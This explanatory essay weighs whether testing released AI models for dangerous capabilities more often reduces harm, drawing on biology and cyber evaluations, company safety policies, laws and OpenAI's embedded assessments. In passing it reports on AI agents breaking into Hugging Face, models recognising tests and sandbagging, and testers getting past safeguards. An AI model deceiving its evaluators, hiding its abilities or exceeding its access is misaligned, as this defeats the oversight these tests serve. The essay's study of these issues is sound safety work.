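# Does testing deployed AI models for dangerous capabilities more often improve outcomes?

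## What is tested, and what a better outcome would be

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or mounting a large cyberattack. Developers run these tests before releasing a model. Government institutes and independent organisations run their own, and some testers test a model again after release. Whether they should do so more often is an open policy question. More tests will almost certainly produce more findings, but it is much less obvious that they make anyone safer.

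Many of these skills are useful to honest people too, so testers need a way to decide when a skill counts as dangerous. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. On that view, the danger depends on the user as well as the model. Advice on growing a virus would do little for a novice with no laboratory but might greatly help a trained technician who has one.

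Developers turn such judgements into rules by setting capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which a developer or a regulation calls for stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that basing thresholds on capabilities is practical because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. However, finding that a model is over a threshold doesn't show whether anyone will ask it to use that ability.

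### A biology test, a cyber test, and who runs them

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four people in the group with models finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team later pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold gain in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished in either group that the trial had little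 power to detect a moderate effect.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied an earlier step in the same process, writing the plan. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The two results do not conflict, since someone with a good protocol still has to carry out the laboratory work. But a threshold based on written protocols would be reached sooner than one based on laboratory work.

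To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once an attacker already has access.

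Developers also test their own models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of a pre-launch version of the company's model Beam. The trial tested whether Beam gave a novice more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It involved no lab work, and Reflection says the study was not statistically significant. This is still the right kind of comparison for a release decision, because it tests how much help a new model adds to what people can already get.

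Among independent evaluators, Irregular specialises in hacking and SecureBio in biology. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluators depend on the developer for access and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got four business days with Astra, though OpenAI had agreed to five. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

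### Safeguard tests and monitoring

A capability test measures what a model can do without its restraints. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the evaluators therefore tested both the launch candidate and a "railfree" version that lacked the usual refusals.

A safeguard test leaves the refusals and filters on and measures how hard a determined person must work to get past them. SecureBio lists this as a separate task from capability testing. A developer can release a more capable model that is harder to misuse, or an equally capable one that is easier to misuse. AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, at least for some kinds of malicious request. Its testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

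Monitoring, unlike testing, tracks a model in actual use. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning when it acts as an agent, and risky reasoning triggers a security response that can interrupt the activity. Monitoring may catch misuse that testers did not anticipate, but it cannot reveal an ability that no user has tried to use.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes capability tests, which measure whether a model is able to cause harm, from alignment evaluations, which examine whether it tends to cause harm even when nobody has asked it to.

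### What "more often" can mean

Testing more often means shortening the testing interval, which is the time between two evaluations of the same deployed model. But "the same model" can describe several situations, and repeating the tests has a different effect in each.

If a tester repeats last month's test on unchanged weights, with the same tools and computing budget, the model's ability is the same. Its answers vary from run to run, so repetition can correct an unlucky score, and a hundred attempts measure a success rate better than ten. But a flaw in the test will affect every run. The tester could also have made all hundred attempts on the first day, without waiting a month to repeat the test.

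Waiting to retest a model makes more sense when the tester will have new methods by then. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computing time, and outsiders get better at it after a release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists as good practice either allowing a margin for such improvement or treating results as valid for a limited time. AISI measured part of this effect and found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and breaks up its tasks) raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%, though the gap has since shown signs of shrinking. A model can therefore cross a threshold when someone publishes a better tool, even if its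 weights haven't changed.

A product's weights often change, because one name may cover several successive checkpoints. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. Chance could explain the increase on The Last Ones with so few attempts, but gains on both networks make a real change more likely.

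Testing each new checkpoint ties the schedule to events. A trigger is an event that prompts a test regardless of the date, such as an update, a new tool or an incident. CSIS recommends that agencies buying frontier systems ask for both recurring evaluations and reassessment after material changes in a model's performance.

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons based on automated benchmarks take days, while simulations of a whole threat, with human participants, require so many resources that they may not be feasible for every model. Anyone who tests more often will therefore probably repeat the benchmarks. One widely used benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of written troubleshooting questions. They are so hard that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI, but a high score still doesn't show that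 a model could help someone make a working virus.

### From a finding to an avoided harm

An outcome is harm that occurred or that somebody prevented, together with any benefit that people lost along the way. A count of the capabilities that testers have detected is not an outcome. For a test to prevent harm, several things must all hold:

- the model has the capability;
- the test shows it;
- somebody acts on the result;
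- the action works;
- without the action, harm would have followed.

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that is over the threshold. Refusals, weak elicitation and too little time can all hide a capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators would miss fewer dangerous capabilities if developers gave them deeper access to the model, more information about it and more time. NPR found that some evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Running the same test twice as often does little to prevent these misses.

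An intervention is an action someone takes after a positive result, such as adding a safeguard, limiting access, delaying or withdrawing a model, or changing its training. OpenAI made several interventions when it found that Astra met its "Critical" cyber threshold. Meeting that threshold means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and isolated its internal work on the model more strictly. This is good evidence that a finding can lead to action, but it is much harder to establish whether the action prevented an attack.

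An example with invented numbers illustrates how much each link matters. Suppose a model has the capability and the test has a 0.8 chance of detecting it. The chance that somebody acts on a positive result is 0.5, the chance that the action works is 0.5, and the chance that serious harm would otherwise follow is 0.1. The probability that testing prevents harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. A perfect test would raise it to 2.5%, while making sure that somebody always acts on the existing test would raise it to 4%.

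The numbers don't include time, and saving time is how more frequent testing should help most. Suppose a company tests its chatbot every three months. On 1 March a stranger publishes a tool that lets the chatbot plan attacks on water utilities. The company discovers the new ability in its 1 June test and ships a filter that blocks such requests in its next scheduled release, on 1 September. If the company tested every month instead, it would learn of the problem on 1 April. But if nobody there had the authority to ship a filter outside the release schedule, the filter would still arrive on 1 September, and an attacker who used the tool in July would still succeed.

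The detection delay, the time between a model crossing a threshold and a test showing it, has fallen from three months to one. The response lag, the time between a positive result and a working intervention, has grown from three months to five. Users and attackers had the unprotected model for six months either way. Before release, a developer can hold a model back until the fix is ready, but after release, people can misuse it during the response lag. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an evaluation's value ultimately depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards.

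### False positives and overdiagnosis

Developers can also act on a test result needlessly. Suppose the questions from a virology test have leaked into a model's training data. The model reproduces the answers, its score passes the threshold, and the developer blocks a wide range of biology questions. When the testers write new questions, the score falls far below the threshold, which shows that the first result was a false positive. Students and researchers lost access to useful answers in the meantime, but a better test could expose the error.

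Suppose a test correctly finds that a model can break into corporate networks, and the developer withdraws the model from all but a few large customers. Small hospitals that had been using it to find holes in their own systems lose access, even though nobody would have used it for an attack. This is overdiagnosis, a correct finding of a capability that would have led to no harm if nobody had found it or acted on it. Repeating the test would not reveal the overdiagnosis, because the test would give the same correct answer each time.

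The term "overdiagnosis" comes from medicine. *Overdiagnosis*, by Brodersen, Schwartz and colleagues, distinguishes it from a false positive. If a woman has breast surgery after an abnormal scan and the removed tissue contains no cancer, the scan was a false positive. An overdiagnosed patient does have a disease by the agreed criteria, but it was never going to cause symptoms or death. The paper also describes "overdefinition", in which doctors lower the cut-off for a disease and so create new patients who are at less risk than the old ones. A developer that lowered its capability thresholds could similarly flag models that pose less risk than those it flagged before.

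*Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that doctors cannot identify individual cases of overdiagnosis, because at early diagnosis they cannot tell a harmless abnormality from one that would later have made the patient ill. Marcus, Prorok and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing Overdiagnosis in Cancer Screening*, therefore define both overdiagnosis and the benefit of screening by comparison with what would have happened without screening. Medical researchers can estimate that by following large groups of screened and unscreened people. AI developers have far fewer models to compare, and they would need to know what strangers would otherwise have chosen to do. If a year passes without an attack after a developer adds a safeguard, the safeguard may have stopped one, or nobody may have been planning one.

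## How often models are tested now

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to test a released model again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Nine cover when or how often the company runs evaluations. Most of the nine name events that trigger a test, such as a new model or a major update. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and Naver give an interval in months.

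The table lists the main rules. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Naver show the rules as METR found them in December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its rules, so the table gives both the old version and the one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Effective compute, in the first row, is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both raises it fourfold.

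| Rule | What starts a test | Longest interval | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Six months | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed event; a much more capable model calls for a separate risk analysis | None for tests; a report every three to six months | Voluntary |
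| OpenAI | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover | None | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind | A first release, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None | Voluntary |
| Amazon | A new frontier model, or a major update to a deployed one | None | Voluntary |
| Microsoft | Stages of training, release, then the calendar | Six months, for a first-stage assessment | Voluntary |
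| Naver | The calendar, or a sixfold rise in performance | Three months | Voluntary, and worded as a goal |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points that the company defines; release; a new report | Six months, for a company's most capable models | Commits companies that sign |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | None for tests; by default, a summary of internal-use assessments every three months | Law |
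| Illinois, SB 315 | Not a testing rule | An audit every year from 2028 | Law |

### Events and dates

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon test when something about a model changes. OpenAI's examples of such changes include an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability and a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Google DeepMind runs automated benchmarks to check whether a later version has changed enough to need a further risk assessment.

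None of these companies sets a deadline for reassessing a model that it hasn't changed. This is a little odd in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. Yet its examples of reasons to retest a deployed model don't include a discovery by an outsider.

Microsoft's rule is the closest to a scheduled retest. The company runs what it calls a leading indicator assessment during training, before release and at least every six months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates its risk from low to critical. The six-month limit applies only to the first assessment, so if that assessment misses a new ability, the schedule does not by itself trigger the deeper one.

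Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the shortest interval between tests. It aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, using computing power as a rough indicator of performance. The schedule covers the risk of people losing control of an AI system, but not the risk of misuse.

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January and doesn't change it. On 1 February, someone outside the company publishes a tool that makes the model much better at hacking. The company would test the model again by 1 April on a schedule like Naver's, or by 1 July on one like Microsoft's. Under rules like OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, the new tool would not clearly trigger a test, because the company itself has not changed anything.

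G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, evaluates its models throughout their life but gives no dates. It can skip the in-depth tests if its model scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitively below a threshold. G42 then presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. That presumption is only as reliable as the other organisation's evaluation.

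Several of these rules also stop covering older models. Google DeepMind's duty to reassess a model ends when the company retires it or deploys a more capable one, even if customers can still use the old one. The six-month limit in the EU Code covers only a company's most capable models. Focusing on newer models is a reasonable use of scarce testing time, since an attacker will usually get more help from the newest one. But a company that follows such a rule exactly may still never retest a model that has been on sale for two years.

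### Anthropic's change from tests to reports

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic tested its models every three months. In October 2024 it switched to testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months, saying that the shorter cycle had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It has since replaced that interval.

Under the later rule, which lasted through version 2.2, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model to see whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky subjects showed a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements by elapsed time because it had no better way to estimate their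 effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

That rule was ambiguous about older models. The standard for comparison was the last model Anthropic had tested comprehensively, which rises as the company releases stronger models. The rule could be read as hardly ever requiring a new test of an old model, or as always requiring one after six months of better elicitation.

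Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced these conditions with Risk Reports, public documents describing what Anthropic's models can do, how someone might misuse them, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so the results no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials could give a better answer, but more powerful models are available by the time one finishes.

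Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly deployed on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. This coverage is broader than under Google DeepMind's rule, because an old model stays in the report for as long as people can use it. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

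The new rule does not set a date for testing. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but those results can be old, and Anthropic may discuss similar models as a group. In the hacking tool example, if the last report came out on 1 January, the next would be due by 1 July, but it could still rely on tests from before the model's release.

Part of Anthropic's first Risk Report assessed whether the company's models could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the company's tests of autonomy had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Running these tests every month would not have helped. Because of the saturation, Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff members rather than on fresh tests.

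Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, ten days before the six-month deadline. The report covers the period up to 15 July, the earliest cutoff the policy allows. It did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between those dates. For a new model, readers have to rely on the system card that Anthropic publishes at release.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure, in its August report, that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Its policy requires it to report cases where its safeguards departed from what it had described earlier. The disclosure is a good argument for regular reports, but it is not evidence about regular capability tests, because the failure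 was in the safeguards and a capability test would not have revealed it.

### What the laws add

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the official rule that comes closest to setting a testing interval. Signing is voluntary. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, which can be a date, an amount of training compute, a new group of users or a new tool. Test results, monitoring findings or serious incidents can then lead to a full assessment.

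Measure 7.6 sets the six-month limit. It requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of their most capable models. They must also update the report whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. According to the wording that METR quotes, Measure 1.2 also requires a full risk assessment in either case. The Code exempts the lighter tests from its standards for rigorous evaluation, which suggests that those standards apply to evaluations in a full assessment. Together, the two measures appear to set a six-month testing interval for a company's leading models, although how much new testing each assessment needs is open to interpretation.

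California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This second requirement doesn't by itself require them to make a new assessment each quarter. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, but an auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without testing any models.

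SB 53 could indirectly make a company's own testing interval binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that committed in that framework to retesting every six months would be legally required to do so. But companies can put their testing commitments in a different document. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the dates in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be binding under California law.

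A company decides how often to test its models if no law sets the interval. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but its leaders and board can change the policy. They published five versions of it between February and July 2026.

### Testing on schedule in practice

Public cases of a company retesting a released model because a scheduled test was due are hard to find. Companies could be running such tests without publishing them, as Microsoft could with its six-monthly assessments, so outsiders can't easily tell whether companies keep to their schedules.

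The clearest case of testing to a deadline is a round of evaluations that Anthropic finished in 2024, three days after its three-month limit. Anthropic (2026) reports the delay in its log of changes to the policy and says the extra days allowed its teams to improve their elicitation. The company doesn't name the model, so the round may not have involved one already on the market. In the same review, the company found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the limit, and the delay probably didn't affect anyone's safety.

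Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) suggests that older models receive little attention. Its discussion of misaligned models runs to more than 60 pages, but only about one page covers models other than Claude Mythos 5 and a second system called Model 2. The short treatment may be justified if the older models are weaker, but it is unlikely to include many new tests.

Outside testers have mostly timed their work around a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, these testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The UK institute's second round of testing on Mythos Preview was an exception, but it was prompted by a newer checkpoint rather than a scheduled date.

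### Assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works temporarily inside a company, with access to some of its internal systems. With enough access, the assessor could examine each new checkpoint as it appears, and the testing interval would matter much less.

The idea gained support after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Apollo Research argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" in September.

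On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest assignment with a published length, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

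METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms at length, METR may sample checkpoints from the run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will monitor training and help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

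These assignments give outsiders far more time than they had before. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The four assignments examine how models tend to behave, and how well OpenAI would notice that behaviour, mostly during training and internal use. None of them repeatedly tests models already on the market for dangerous capabilities. METR's access to several checkpoints of one model may shorten the interval between tests considerably, but only before release.

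Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

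OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo may publish an account of the limits on its work, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because they would let readers see that Apollo had been unable to answer a question, although readers still wouldn't know the answer.

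thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise, partly because they are short pilots and partly because none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. There are plans to continue. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again, but have yet to settle its scope.

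## Four answers to the question

People who disagree about when to test a released model usually disagree about why testing fails to prevent harm. Some think testers find dangerous abilities too late, and want to test more often. Others would test only when something changes. A third group would improve the tests before repeating them, and a fourth would first make sure that somebody acts on the results. Few of them have written directly about how often to test released models, so applying their arguments to that question takes some care.

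### Test more often

If a model breaks into a network during a test, then it can break into that network. If it fails, the testers may simply have used the wrong prompt or tool. The case for frequent testing builds on the lower-bound principle in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

1. A test shows the least that a model can do, not the most.
2. People keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, and the next test can use what they have found.
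3. The later a developer learns of a dangerous ability, the less time it has to add a safeguard before someone misuses that ability.
4. Developers should therefore test released models at short intervals.

The fact that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities is a reason to test again only if the next test uses better methods. Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of hacking tasks with the developer's own tools, and would score 70% with a tool that someone publishes in March. Monthly tests with the old tools would keep giving about 40%, while a single test in April with the new tool would give about 70%.

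In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how a dangerous capability can go unnoticed when the interval between tests is long. Some safety policies rely on precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that testers expect a model to show before it develops the dangerous ones. If the gap between the two is smaller than the testers expected, the dangerous skill can arrive before the next scheduled test. More frequent testing would make this less likely. The paper is mainly about models that grow more capable through training, but Barnett and Thiergart note that enhancements made after training can also produce dangerous abilities, so the reasoning applies to released models too.

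Further testing can change a developer's assessment of a model. OpenAI at first judged only that Astra might reach the company's Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet it. But OpenAI was still preparing the model for release and had new evidence to consider, so the case supports thorough testing more than frequent testing.

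OpenAI does openly favour more frequent testing, although for a different reason. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it says it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and has built automated evaluations to keep up. That is a good reason to test every new version, but not to keep testing a released version that hasn't changed.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts that tests give a lower bound but objects to the emphasis on lower bounds, because "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The objection has force, because a developer that releases a model without extra safeguards is assuming that the model's ability is below a threshold, and a lower bound cannot support that assumption.

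One way to deal with this is to add a margin for later improvement, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as good practice. A developer that expects outsiders to add 20 points to a model's score could treat a score of 40% as 60% when it chooses safeguards. A large enough margin would make many later tests unnecessary, but it would also put restrictions on models that never needed them. It is also hard to know how large the margin should be because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a model.

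### Test when something changes

How dangerous a model is depends on its weights, the tools connected to it, the people who can use it and the safeguards around it. As long as these stay the same, a new test will mostly repeat the old result. The developer controls most of these factors, so it usually knows when one changes. Since skilled testers are scarce, developers should save their time for updates, new tools, wider access and incidents.

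Testing for an ability that existing safeguards already cover is also of little use, and OpenAI's rule allows for this. If OpenAI already protects a model as though it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, another test for that ability would not change what the company does. It would still need to test whether the model could help an expert create a dangerous new one, which is part of its higher, Critical threshold. Similarly, if OpenAI has judged a model to be below its High threshold, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

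All this depends on the developer noticing every change that matters, but outsiders can improve a model's performance without telling its developer. Barnett and Thiergart cite the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A developer that waited for its own next update before retesting could have missed this improvement.

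A defender of triggers can answer that developers can add the publication of a scaffold to their list. OpenAI already says that it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. That could work well for a published tool with dramatic results, but it would work less well for a long series of small improvements. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on some benchmarks rise steadily as people find better ways to use the same underlying model. Each improvement may look too small to prompt a test, but ten together might take the model over a threshold, which a scheduled test would catch.

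Neither rule works well when criminals keep a tool secret. The developer would not learn of the tool in time to trigger a test, and a scheduled test would not reveal what the tool can do unless the testers had independently built something as good.

Triggers also depend on people outside the company reporting what they see. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe in real-world conditions, and that developers and regulators also need incident reporting and monitoring after release, both of which could supply triggers. However, *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) found that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for ordinary software. It proposes standard flaw reports and agreed rules for the researchers who submit them. Without a working channel, a user who discovers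 a dangerous ability may have no good way to prompt a new test.

A company that tests in response to triggers also has to decide whether one has occurred. One of OpenAI's triggers is an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but the company may need to test an update to find one. Quick automated tests can partly solve this problem. In ambiguous cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model. The group may judge well, but a company that is eager to ship an update has a reason to conclude that nothing important has changed. A fixed date leaves less room for this, because if a company has promised to publish test results by 1 July, anyone can see on 2 July whether it has done so.

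Fixed test dates also have a serious weakness, because they are unrelated to risk. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1 January and lets it run programs on users' computers from 2 January. Under a six-month schedule with no triggers for earlier tests, the company would not have to test the chatbot with this access until July. A monthly schedule would shorten the delay, but the company could avoid it entirely by testing before the change. Short intervals can also make tests less thorough, as Anthropic said of its three-month cycle.

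Triggers are therefore the better rule for changes a developer makes itself, while fixed dates are useful mainly for capability gains that build up without anyone reporting them. A company can use both by testing after each important change and setting a deadline for the next test in case it notices no such change. The more reliably its triggers catch important changes, the longer it can safely wait between scheduled tests.

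### Make the tests better first

If a tester checks every month whether a chatbot can write malicious code, but never checks whether it can talk a help-desk worker into resetting a password, the tester will miss the second ability every time.

Some people want to improve the tests before running them more often. They think many misses, like this one, come from the design of the test, so every repetition has the same blind spot. Each repetition also takes time that testers could have spent on more realistic tasks or stronger elicitation. Their argument depends on the premise that most misses come from faults that every repetition shares, not from bad luck or from abilities that people unlock after the test.

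Barnett and Thiergart provide much of the support for that premise, though they think tests are useful. In principle, testers could establish whether people can misuse an existing model, provided the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses for it. A developer can give testers an advantage by letting them use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks. Testers with that access can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a government with a large budget and its own experts. They lose the advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do the same.

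Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests fall short of this standard, either because testers overlook an important route to harm or because they fail to bring out the model's full ability. They also describe problems that a more thorough test would not solve:

- Testers cannot establish a ceiling on a model's ability, because a later improvement in tools or training may let it do what it failed to do before.
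- They cannot reliably predict what future models will do.
- A model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.
- Nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

In one of their scenarios, a dangerous ability appears at the same moment as the weaker ability that should have served as a warning. Even daily testing would not create a warning period, but it would still reveal the dangerous ability sooner. That may be enough before release, since the developer can withhold the model. After release, attackers may have the ability as soon as the testers do.

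People who run and study evaluations describe similar weaknesses. Many earlier tests prompted models as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Repeating such a test on a model that now uses tools and works through long tasks could miss much of what it can do. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a complete system and then to several interacting agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results provide much information about a model outside the settings where researchers test it.

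AISI thinks the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but says they can provide a snapshot of its capabilities and vulnerabilities. These results may be imprecise, which is a reason to improve the method, but even precise results go out of date.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science on loss of control is "nascent". Loss of control is the danger that AI systems will undermine or escape human authority. She thinks it is too soon to talk about having outsiders verify companies' safety claims, because those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the company's training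 taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

Cotra thinks the field needs more evidence above all. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, as scientists do, check them in varied ways, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Publishing it would let companies copy methods that work for their competitors, bring in scientists who have less to gain from moving quickly, and help readers tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones.

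Cotra's argument, which doesn't address how often to test, applies less strongly to dangerous capabilities than to loss of control. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has shown that it can do so, whatever its motives. Her argument is more relevant when a model fails. If the testers don't know whether the model lacked the ability, hid it or needed a better tool, they learn very little from watching it fail again next month.

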